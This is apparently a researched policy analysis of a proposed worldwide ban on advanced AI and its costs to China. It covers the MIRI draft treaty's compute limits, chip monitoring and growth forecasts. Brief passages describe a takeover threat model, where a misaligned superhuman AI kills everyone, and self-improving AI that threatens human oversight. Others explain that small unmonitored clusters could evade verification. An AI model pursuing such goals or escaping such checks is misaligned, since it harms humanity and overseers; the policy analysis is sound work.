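# What China would give up under a worldwide ban on advanced AI development

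## What a ban would prohibit and what it would leave in place

A worldwide ban on advanced AI development is a proposed agreement under which governments would stop everyone, including companies and state laboratories, from building AI more capable than today's. Its advocates mainly want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. China matters to the proposal because Chinese and American companies build most frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Whether Beijing would sign depends partly on what it would have to give up, and a rule against training bigger models would take away something quite different from a rule that closes data centres.

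### Who wants a halt, and why China has to be in it

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal starts from the belief that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full argument. An automated training process adjusts billions of numerical weights in a modern AI, so engineers do not write its goals by hand, and nobody can tell from the weights what it will try to do. A system with the wrong goals and enough ability might kill everyone, either to stop humans from building competitors or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

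Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough for a halt. They cite a 2023 survey that asked respondents from top AI conferences how likely an outcome as bad as extinction would be if AI came to outperform humans at every task. 38% gave it at least a 10% chance, and most put it lower.

By autumn 2026, bills to ban superintelligence had reached legislatures in both the United States and Britain, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes an American bill that would make the ban permanent and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. Campaigners pressed for more. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged states to act before another warning shot. When world leaders at the United Nations called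 for reining in the AI race, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, welcomed the calls but asked for practical measures in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026).

None of this binds China, and a halt without China would be short. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might hold for a couple of years, until the next-closest developer caught up.

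### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement (the "MIRI draft") with fifteen articles and commentary. They describe its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

It regulates AI mainly by limiting training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Compute tracks capability only roughly, but developers can estimate it before a run begins, whereas they learn what a model can do only once it exists. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train freely. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must first report the run, hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data, and use only methods from an approved list. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must then both approve the run in writing, so an official from either country could stop a medium-sized training run in the other. Above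 10^24 FLOP, Article IV prohibits training.

A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training a model gets after its first large run. Any further training of a model built before the agreement counts as post-training, so nobody could avoid the main limit by starting from an old model.

These limits are well below the compute used to train frontier models. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the maximum. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, which many mid-sized firms could afford. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found four that specify a threshold for prohibition. MIRI's is the strictest at 10^24 FLOP, followed by one at 10^25 and two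 at 10^27.

The draft would require monitoring of AI chips, because limits on training would mean little without it. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners, with inspectors and cameras added. Owners of small clusters would move their chips to larger sites and use them remotely.

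The choice of 16 makes sense next to the training limits. One H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that serves as the draft's yardstick, so sixteen perform 1.58 × 10^16. If a training run achieves 40% of that peak, the cluster delivers about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second:

- 10^22 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days
- 10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 158 million seconds, or about 5 years

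Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times, 7.3 days to the reporting threshold and 2 years to the prohibited one, because they assume 50% utilisation and an 8-bit format that doubles the chip's speed. On either set of assumptions, the owner of an unmonitored cluster could cross the reporting threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the prohibited one. The post-training limit would be easier to exceed, since the same sixteen chips could reach 10^23 FLOP in six months at the slower rate and in about ten weeks at the faster one.

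A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. The owner of a site built for frontier training would have to use it for something else or leave much of it idle.

It is doubtful that the rule on small clusters could be enforced. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can usually find facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents, chiefly by satellite, but that detection gets much harder below that size. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 probably cannot be monitored reliably. The rule would therefore depend on each government policing its own territory, and rival governments would want intrusive checks before they trusted that it was doing so.

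Inspectors would track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until the agreement's technical body approved its monitoring. The governing council could also cap yearly output at enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth.

Sales of AI chips between member states would be presumed approved, which could ease China's access to chips that American export controls now restrict. But sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consensus, so the United States could block them.

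Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, AI chip fabrication, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. Some of this work could continue under supervision, and the technical body would ban the rest. The line between the two is unsettled, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which uses the draft as its example, deliberately leaves it open. A freeze on better fabrication would hurt a country that trails in chipmaking more than the leader, because it would also stop that country from catching up.

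The draft still allows and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis, materials science, industrial automation and robots for particular tasks. The technical body may even authorise training above 10^24 FLOP, under supervision, for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These exemptions could cover much of what Chinese industry wants from AI, but either founding power may veto an exemption.

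China's veto comes from its seat on the Executive Council, whose first members are only the United States and China. The council adopts new measures by consensus, and either member can overrule the technical body. In an emergency, that body's director can tighten limits immediately for thirty days. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have given China far less power, with one of fifteen seats on a council that decided most matters by majority vote.

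China can use its veto to block new burdens, but it needs American consent to loosen existing ones. As long as either side objects, a plant awaiting approval stays shut and a requested exemption does not take effect.

China could not join the ban, leave and then go back to where it started. A state may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, language that older arms control treaties also use. During those months it must surrender or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, a requirement that Scher and colleagues acknowledge goes beyond what they readily find in earlier treaties. After withdrawing, the state would remain open to sanctions, sabotage or military strikes if others had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

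### Whether existing models may keep running

Every estimate of China's losses depends heavily on whether people may keep using models whose training exceeded the new limits. A ban that forbids this would shut down services that firms and ministries already rely on, while one that allows it would take away only what future models would have added.

The ban would allow existing models to keep running, with conditions. No article explicitly grants this permission, but it follows from Article IV, which limits training, because running a finished model (inference) is not training. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues include "running old models" among the permitted activities and see legitimate reasons to keep services such as existing versions of ChatGPT going. MIRI says people may continue to use models created before the agreement, including those above 10^24 FLOP, and may post-train them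 with up to 10^23 FLOP.

Prohibiting openly released models would hardly work anyway, since people everywhere already have copies. Running a model also takes little hardware. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model needing 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a single cluster of a few chips. A Chinese manufacturer could therefore keep running an existing open model on a machine below the 16-unit limit, without on-site inspection.

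Improvement would slow sharply but not stop. The limit on post-training compute would be about a fortieth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, so firms could adapt an old model to new tasks but could not rebuild it. They could also find better ways to prompt it, which Scher and colleagues expect might improve its performance considerably on some tests.

Existing models could still become unavailable. Article VII requires owners to power off their chips, under inspection, wherever the technical body finds that it cannot verify how they use them. Barnett calls this a last resort and notes that it would end the economic benefit of running models.

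The other condition is that the models not be too dangerous. The permission depends on Scher and colleagues' judgement, as of August 2025, that existing models could not obviously do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. Barnett, writing a year later, classes any model that can substantially help build a dangerous successor as itself catastrophically dangerous, and would want monitoring of how people use it. MIRI had already mentioned anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up development inside the companies. A later agreement would leave China with better models, but the best of them might no longer qualify for unrestricted use.

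### Three versions of a ban

The MIRI draft is one of several designs, and changing a few clauses would considerably change how much China would give up. Comparing it with a milder version and a harsher one is therefore useful.

The narrow ban stops only the training of more capable general models and leaves chips and existing models unrestricted. Its closest precedent is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft whose main provision is a ceiling on training compute. The strict ban also stops production of new AI chips and closes data centres that inspectors cannot check. Scher and colleagues discuss halting production of all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring production proved infeasible, but leave it out of their own text because the chips are so useful for permitted work.

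| | Narrow ban | MIRI draft | Strict ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training more capable general models | Prohibited | Prohibited, with a limit below the 2025 frontier | Prohibited |
| Running existing models | Free | Allowed; large clusters under monitoring | Allowed only in data centres open to inspection |
| New AI chips | Free | Allowed from monitored plants; output caps possible | None |
| Data centres | Free | Declared and inspected above 16 H100-equivalents | Closed if inspectors cannot check them |
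| Research on better AI chips | Free | Restricted | Restricted |

The table does not show that a country under the strict ban would gradually lose the means to run the models it was allowed to keep. AI chips typically last only a few years, and the country could not make or buy new ones.

The boundaries between the versions are also not firm. The MIRI draft already contains provisions that could lead to the strict ban: the halt for unmonitored plants, the output caps and the power-off rule. If China and the United States could not agree on inspections, the draft might become close to a strict ban without any amendment.

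The narrow ban would require China to give up the least, but it would probably be the hardest to keep. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower, and finds that as computing capacity grows during the pause, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, so the others have less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation holds for 18.9 months. That figure depends on assumptions chosen for illustration, but the mechanism is plausible and gives negotiators a reason to restrict chips as well as training.

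### How to count a loss

China's loss from a ban is the difference between two futures:

loss = what China could expect with no ban − what it could expect with the ban

The first term, the no-ban baseline, is what China could expect given the obstacles it would face anyway, such as export controls and American competition. This differs from both its situation today and everything that enthusiasts promise for AI. The second term has to account for the ban binding everyone. That matters a great deal for military power, because China's rivals would also give up future systems. Where the second term is larger, for instance if chip imports became easier, the loss is negative and China gains.

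Each benefit in the baseline is kept, delayed or lost. It is *kept* if existing AI can supply it and the ban leaves that AI running. It is *delayed* if it needs more capable AI and would arrive once the restrictions end. It is *lost* if it never arrives, for example because a data centre becomes obsolete while it stands idle.

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that without a ban AI would add 10 units to China's yearly output by 2040, and that models that existed when the ban was signed could supply 6 of them. Under a narrow ban, China would lose 4 units a year and keep the other 6. Under a strict ban, it would also lose part of the 6 as the chips wore out.

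Whether the 4 units count as delayed or lost depends on how long the halt lasts. The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers can build superintelligence safely. They think this could take decades, but that even five years might cut the risk substantially. A five-year halt would mostly postpone China's gains. If the halt lasted until 2060, everyone who signed would have retired before the gains arrived, and China would have to manage the decades when its population ages fastest with the AI it already had.

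## China's AI plans and how far they depend on more capable models

The Chinese government has published its aims for AI over the next decade in enough detail to assess how a ban would affect each one. Most of them concern diffusion, meaning the spread of existing AI through firms, public services and households. China's leading AI companies want more than diffusion, and they would lose much more under a ban than the government's planners would.

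### What the government has planned

China's central AI programme is AI Plus, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council wants adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it wants the whole economy and society to run on AI by 2035.

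The document does not explain how officials will measure adoption. The 70% could refer to people, households, firms or devices sold. "Smart devices" include phones, cars, home appliances and wearables, so if a phone with a built-in assistant counts, China could get close to the target just by replacing old phones. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, reads the percentages as signals to party officials and firms about where to focus. She thinks output per worker in each industry would be a better test of success. Under a ban, China could still easily meet such loose targets with the models it already has.

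China's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* sets a target of raising core digital industries from 10.5% of GDP to 12.5% by 2030. At China's 2025 GDP of about 140 trillion yuan, the extra two percentage points would be worth some 2.8 trillion yuan a year. Planners class the target as "anticipatory", not binding, and much of the growth could come from electronics, telecoms and ordinary software. The national planning agency also forecasts that AI-related industries will exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030. If that figure counts sales, as industry totals often do, it is not comparable to a share of GDP.

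China's 15th Five-Year Plan promises "extraordinary measures" for key technologies and gives AI far more space than the 2021 plan did. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six.

A ban would disrupt the measures that support AI Plus more than it would disrupt the plan's targets. Two of the eight supporting measures listed by the State Council conflict directly with the MIRI draft. One is research on better models and training methods, and the other is the push for advanced AI chips and very large computing clusters. Work on datasets, skills, standards, open-source communities and finance could mostly continue.

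### Diffusion or the frontier

Many analysts think China is pursuing widespread adoption of AI while American companies pursue superintelligence. If the analysts are right, Beijing could sign a ban and give up little of what it had planned.

China's official planning documents set no numerical targets for how capable AI models should be. The Five-Year Plan refers once to exploring paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and specialists disagree about what that means. Johanna Costigan, a writer in the DigiChina forum, translates it as "general-purpose AI", a looser idea than the American one of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. She notes that the government's 2026 work report leaves the term out. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that the planners now do mean AGI,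 because they list it separately from general-purpose large models. Even so, Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks with officials, argues for diffusion. In *China's AI Strategy*, he compares the American approach to a Daoist's quest for immortality and Chinese AI to a skilled craftsman who gets better at one trade after another. He doubts that the leap to superintelligence will ever come. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment is more cautious about what will happen but describes the leadership's view similarly. In interviews collected in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), Sheehan says Xi Jinping sees AI as something that enables many industries, whereas Americans judge every development by whether it brings AGI closer.

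Di's description from September 2025 fits the companies much less well a year later. In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, spent nearly four hours explaining his strategy to investors, and a transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript (Feng 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but an investor in the company reportedly vouched for it (李 and 温 2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*).

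Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on AGI and that its products are by-products. In his account, models learned to reason step by step in 2025 and to act as agents in 2026, and next they must learn continually from experience, as people do. After that, he expects a model to be able to develop its own successor, and capable robots to follow. He called today's markets "sesame seeds" compared with what is still to come.

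Other companies have similar aims:

- **Zhipu** (also called Z.ai) began a two-year plan in July 2026 with "full self-training" as one of its four priorities, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山* (2026). Days earlier it had sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion, all of which it intends to spend by the end of 2027. Its co-founder Tang Jie regards AI that improves itself as a critical path to AGI and also as a new risk to human oversight, as Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reports.
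- **Moonshot** gives AGI and globalisation as its goals, Chorzempa told Thompson.
- **Alibaba**'s chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects AI to improve itself through repeated contact with the physical world until it surpasses what it learned from humans, according to Qian.
- **Tencent**'s chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, recounts.

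A report by researchers from leading universities and technology companies also sets out five stages towards AI that improves without human help (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026).

Some of this is salesmanship. Liang was talking to investors, and Zhipu's chief executive gave an interview about AGI just before the company went public. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, points to a Shanghai bar named after AGI as a sign of how loosely Chinese businesses use the term. The companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. Even MiniMax, which its Chinese peers consider purely commercial, is moving towards self-improving AI by automating its own engineering. It said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code.

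jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they may see less reason for a ban, but they would lose just as much under one, because its limits apply whatever the developer hopes to build. Liang puts DeepSeek's computing capacity at 20,000 H100-class chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). At 40% utilisation, those chips would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours.

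The diffusion thesis describes the Chinese state fairly well but describes China's leading AI companies badly. The state and these companies are also growing closer. *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026) lists the national AI industry fund among the investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised more than 50 billion yuan in June 2026. Some developers also see diffusion as a way to reach the frontier. CSET's *Wuhans AI Development* describes developers in Wuhan who expect city-wide deployment to produce the data from which AGI will emerge. Under a ban, they could still deploy the systems and collect the data, but they could not use it to train a much more capable general model.

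How much the companies would lose also depends on how they would fare without a ban. Liang thinks DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the United States. He hopes to cut the gap to six months or even three with a fraction of the computing power, and a ban would end that attempt. Many in the American laboratories expect the gap to widen instead, because they think whoever has the most chips will pull away once AI speeds up AI research. If they are right, a ban would protect Chinese companies from falling further behind. Liang himself says DeepSeek could not afford to train a model the size of America's largest even if it spent the whole 50 billion yuan.

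### The six fields under a ban

The table gives a rough judgement for each field of AI Plus under the MIRI draft, assuming that existing models stay available.

| Field | What existing AI can supply | What needs more capable AI | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Coding, data analysis, specialised models, automated laboratories | Systems that run a whole research programme | Largest loss |
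| Industry | Inspection, scheduling, design, customer service, farm drones | Agents that learn a job; general-purpose robots | Partial loss |
| Consumption | Assistants and smart devices | Household robots | Mostly kept |
| Livelihoods | Tutoring, help with diagnosis, health advice | Physical care of the old and the young | Advice kept, physical care delayed |
| Governance | Paperwork, forecasting, monitoring | Little that the plan specifies | Mostly kept |
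| Global cooperation | Open models, shared computing, training | Models that overtake American ones | Mostly kept, with a possible gain |

Science would suffer most because the State Council wants AI to speed up original discoveries as well as routine laboratory work. Specialised systems could continue, such as the automated laboratories Di describes at the robotics company MegaRobo, which run and refine experiments around the clock. The MIRI draft encourages applications of this kind. But China would have to wait for a general model that could plan years of research. Some "AI plus science" work is research on AI itself. Qian reports that the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute built a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and the institute presented the work as part of AI Plus. The draft's restrictions on AI research would probably cover this work.

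In industry, much of the programme calls for narrow systems. Law professor Angela Zhang says in the DigiChina forum that robotaxis already operate in more than 20 Chinese cities. Replacing office staff is harder. Liang Wenfeng argues that today's AI cannot do it because people must give it all the background again for each task (elsewhere, *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？*, 2026). He thinks models will need continual learning to count as the next generation.

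A ban would obstruct continual learning in two ways. The MIRI draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI. It also limits post-training compute, and a model that updated its weights as it worked would use up that allowance. Chinese employers might therefore have capable assistants for decades without getting the artificial colleague that Liang is trying to build.

The State Council also wants AI to support elder care, childcare and people with disabilities. Existing models can do part of this work, such as reminding patients to take medicine or keeping lonely people company. Liang puts robots that do housework and look after old people last in his sequence of AI advances, after self-improving AI. If he is right about the order, a ban would delay these robots for as long as it lasted. Robots trained for single tasks might arrive sooner, since the draft permits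 them.

Global cooperation is the field where China might gain from a ban. Di wants China to win over developing countries with cheap open models, even at a loss. Better American models could now make that offer less attractive at any time, but under a ban nobody could release a much better general model, and suppliers would compete more on price. Liang expects China to become the largest and cheapest producer of AI in any case. However, a ban would also take away Chinese developers' chance to take the lead.

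### Why published models would survive

Chinese companies have published many of their best models as open weights, files that anyone can download and run. Under a ban, governments could not recall the copies people had already downloaded, and licences would not prevent people from using them. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets others use and modify it freely. Customers of a closed model depend on the company's servers, which inspectors could order switched off.

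AI Plus explicitly supports open source, and Liang says DeepSeek will publish even its strongest models, in the same versions it runs itself. Either position could change before a ban took effect. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of Shanghai's main AI conference, laboratory leaders say the government has not pressed them to close their models, but Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting advanced ones. Chorzempa notes that nothing in the Five-Year Plan stops a company such as Alibaba from becoming more closed. The models the public kept under a ban would depend on what companies had published before it began.

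Having a model's weights also doesn't guarantee a usable service. Asked about rivals who might copy his models, Liang said he worried only that they would fail to get them running. A large model needs suitable chips and skilled engineers, and DeepSeek claims to run its own models more cheaply than outsiders can. Open weights would protect China from losing the technology, but many small firms would still rely on a few large providers.

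### How fast a frozen model loses value

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly a model loses economic value when its developer stops improving it. The rate probably varies a lot by task. Summarising a contract in 2035 will be much like summarising one today, but a coding assistant trained only on software from 2026 or earlier would soon give bad advice.

Outdated knowledge is the easiest problem to fix. A model can look up recent facts with a search tool, and under the MIRI draft its owner could also retrain it with up to 10^23 FLOP. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter (a weight the model uses at a given moment) for each token, a word or part of a word. Liang says the largest Chinese models have tens of billions of active parameters, against perhaps 800 billion for the largest American one. Taking 40 billion for a Chinese model:

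- Chinese model: 10^23 ÷ (6 × 4 × 10^10) ≈ 420 billion tokens
- American model: 10^23 ÷ (6 × 8 × 10^11) ≈ 21 billion tokens

Even if the ceiling applied over a model's whole lifetime, its Chinese owner could train it on about 42 billion more tokens a year for ten years. That should be plenty to keep up with new laws, products and programming tools. The smaller Chinese models would also be easier to keep current than the larger American ones. Teaching new skills by trial and error would use up the allowance faster, because the model has to generate many attempts for each one it learns from.

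Companies often drop a working model because a competitor has released a better one. A worldwide ban would mostly remove that pressure, so models could stay in use much longer than they do now. Their value to China might even rise for some years as firms learned to use them. Many Chinese organisations still have basic computing changes to make before they can get much out of any model. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China cites an estimate that cloud use is about 28% in China and 60% in the United States.

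Liang expects business demand for the current generation of AI to grow quickly and then reach a limit that more computing power would not raise. He also told investors that if the technology stopped advancing, DeepSeek could focus entirely on selling access to its models and still earn enough to support a listed company.

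## Growth from using AI: the forecasts and how credible they are

Published forecasts of what the use of AI will add to China's economy range from almost nothing to more than 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. The better-documented ones mostly fall between 0.1 and 0.8 points. Forecasters generally had the AI of 2023 to 2025 in mind, so China could keep most of these gains under a narrow ban that stopped only the training of more capable models. The bigger possible loss is AI that speeds up research, which few forecasters try to measure.

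### From a faster task to a richer country

AI raises output by letting people do tasks with less labour. If an insurance clerk can process a claim in 40 minutes instead of an hour, the firm can handle more claims or the clerk can do other work. Economists count the saving as a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain.

For a whole economy, a simple formula adds up the savings:

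TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × labour cost saved on each × labour's share of total cost

The best-known calculation of this kind is by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT, for the United States. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), set out his inputs. Tasks exposed to AI account for 20% of American wages. Automation would pay for 23% of them within ten years, and it would cut their labour cost by 27%. Acemoglu's published result of 0.7% implies that labour makes up about 56% of costs:

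0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.56 ≈ 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 points a year

The result is much smaller than the gains found in experiments. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), reports productivity gains of 10% to 65% in studies of particular tasks such as coding and professional writing. But on Acemoglu's inputs, firms would automate less than 5% of the economy's tasks in a decade, so even a large saving on each one would add little overall.

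Philippe Aghion, another Nobel laureate, and Simon Bunel use the same framework and get 6.8% over ten years, almost ten times Acemoglu's estimate. They assume 60% exposure, with 50% of exposed tasks worth automating and a 40% saving on those. The first change triples Acemoglu's estimate, the second slightly more than doubles it, and the third raises it by about half. So they disagree with Acemoglu mostly about how many tasks AI can do and how often using it is profitable, and much less about how much it saves on each task.

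### The same sum for China

Today's AI can help with a smaller share of jobs in China than in the United States. Goldman Sachs reports that farming, manufacturing and construction trades account for about half of Chinese jobs, compared with 19% of American jobs. Finance, insurance and professional services account for under 3% in China and 14% in the United States.

A crude adjustment is to assume that AI does nothing in farming, factories and building, and is equally useful everywhere else. China's exposure would then be 50/81, or 62%, of America's. The IMF's occupation-based exposure scores give the same ratio. Weighted by each sector's share of GDP, they come to about 0.41 for China and 0.66 for the United States.

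The share of tasks worth automating should also be lower. As a stand-in, one can use the IMF's index of AI preparedness, which covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. China scores 0.64 and the United States 0.77, a ratio of 83%. Leaving the other two inputs alone gives:

| Input | US, Acemoglu | China, rescaled | US, Aghion and Bunel | China, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
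| Tasks exposed | 20% | 12% | 60% | 37% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 19% | 50% | 42% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 27% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour's share of cost | 56% | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 0.4% | 6.8% | 3.5% |

GDP would rise by more than TFP, because firms invest more when investment becomes more productive. In the IMF's simulations, world GDP rises about 1.6 times as much as TFP. At that ratio, China's economy would be between 0.6% and 5.6% larger after ten years. Based on its 2025 size of 140 trillion yuan, that would be roughly 0.8 to 8 trillion yuan a year.

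The rescaling could be wrong in either direction. Peng Wensheng, former head of the research institute at the Chinese investment bank CICC, points out in *彭文生：AI不是泡沫，就业也无大忧* (2026) that low wages make it less attractive to replace workers. But he also notes that low wages did not stop China from adopting robots. Chinese factory wages are far below American ones, yet China passed the United States in robots per worker in 2020 and installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Peng's explanation is that with so many robots in use, repairs, spare parts and software cost each owner less. The same could happen with AI. Cerutti and colleagues also concede that their scores count only people's jobs, so the scores may understate what AI does for the machines in Chinese factories.

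### Putting the forecasts on one scale

Some forecasts give a higher growth rate and others a larger economy at a later date, and the two are easy to confuse.

Goldman Sachs expects generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) to add 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to Chinese growth by 2030. It raised its forecast from 0.1 after DeepSeek's breakthrough made faster adoption look likely. It expects adoption to exceed 30% by 2030 and be complete within 15 years, making the economy 8% larger in all, compared with 15% for the United States. But the bank left its official growth forecast for China unchanged because the path of adoption was too uncertain.

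Cerutti and colleagues put productivity gains for each country into a model of the world economy that includes trade, investment and interest rates. After ten years, China's output is 1.2% higher in their low case and 3.5% higher in their high case. The American figures are 1.8% and 5.4%.

Oxford Economics' *Rethinking China's productivity prospects in the era of AI* (2024) forecasts that China's economy will be more than 6% larger by 2050 than the firm previously forecast. The full effect of AI could be larger, because the earlier forecast may already have included some AI. CICC (2024) expects AI to raise China's GDP in 2035 by 9.8%. Its economists broke jobs down into basic abilities that recur across occupations, an approach Peng thinks suits AI agents better than a list of tasks.

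The highest figures include two older forecasts from consultancies. In 2017 PwC forecast that AI would raise China's GDP by 26% by 2030 (reported in Meng, *China is betting big on AI*). Accenture expected AI to add up to 1.6 percentage points to yearly growth by 2035 (reported in Soo, *AI to boost China's growth, with manufacturing and agriculture to benefit*). In June 2026 Lu Zhe, chief economist at the brokerage Soochow Securities, cited a gain of 3.5 percentage points in China's potential growth rate by 2035 (Yicai, *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China's GDP Growth*, 2026).

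| Forecast for China | As published | Average points of growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs, rescaled | (TFP 0.4% higher after ten years) | 0.04 |
| Cerutti and colleagues | GDP 1.2% to 3.5% higher after ten years | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Oxford Economics | GDP over 6% higher by 2050 than in its earlier forecast | 0.2 |
| Aghion and Bunel's inputs, rescaled | (TFP 3.5% higher after ten years) | 0.35 |
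| Goldman Sachs | 0.2 to 0.3 points by 2030; GDP 8% higher at full adoption | 0.5 over 15 years |
| CICC | GDP 9.8% higher in 2035 | 0.8 |
| Accenture | Up to 1.6 points by 2035 | 1.6 |
| PwC, 2017 | GDP 26% higher by 2030 | 1.7 |
| Soochow Securities, citing others | Growth rate 3.5 points higher by 2035 | See below |

The two rescaled rows count TFP alone; with the extra investment they would be about 0.06 and 0.55.

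The BIS gives no figure for China, but its work supports the view that China will gain less than rich countries. Gambacorta and colleagues' bulletin simulates a decade in which AI adds half a percentage point a year to American TFP. GDP rises on average by over two percentage points more in advanced economies than in emerging ones. If emerging economies closed half of their gap in AI preparedness with the United States, the difference would shrink to less than one point. China is already among the best prepared emerging economies, so it should do better than their average.

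An earlier BIS paper, *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025), looks for effects that have already happened by comparing growth from 2022 to 2023 in 16 industries across 56 economies. Industries more exposed to AI grew faster, and the difference was larger in better-prepared countries. With a standard step up in preparedness, the growth gap between a highly exposed industry and a barely exposed one was about two percentage points wider. AI probably didn't cause much of this. ChatGPT had been out for only a few weeks when 2023 began, and good digital infrastructure and skilled workers would help finance and information services grow even without AI.

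### Where the 3.5-point figure came from

A rise of 3.5 points in China's growth rate would be extraordinary. Citi forecasts growth of 4.7% for 2026, so a rise that large would take the rate above 8% if nothing else slowed the economy.

The English version of Lu's article credits the number to "some institutions", and the Chinese original, 第一财经's *AI如何拉动中国经济？* (2026), credits it to unnamed overseas institutions. The most likely source is the American investment bank Morgan Stanley. Its chief China economist, Robin Xing, estimates that faster adoption could lift China's TFP by more than 3.5 percentage points by 2035, according to The Standard's *Chinas K shaped economy to last two more years Robin Xing says*. Both the number and the year match Lu's. The IMF's high case could also be the source, since it dates from 2025 and gives 3.5% after ten years.

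Both of these are most naturally read as totals over a decade, which makes them about a tenth as large as a permanent rise of 3.5 points in yearly growth. Lu's Chinese text supports this reading, because the same sentence puts the gain in 2026 and 2027 at 0.2 to 0.3 points a year, and a decade of gains at or slightly above that rate adds up to around 3.5%. The article, or a source between it and the bank's report, probably mistook a larger economy for a faster-growing one. On this reading, the figure is about 0.35 points a year, in the middle of the table.

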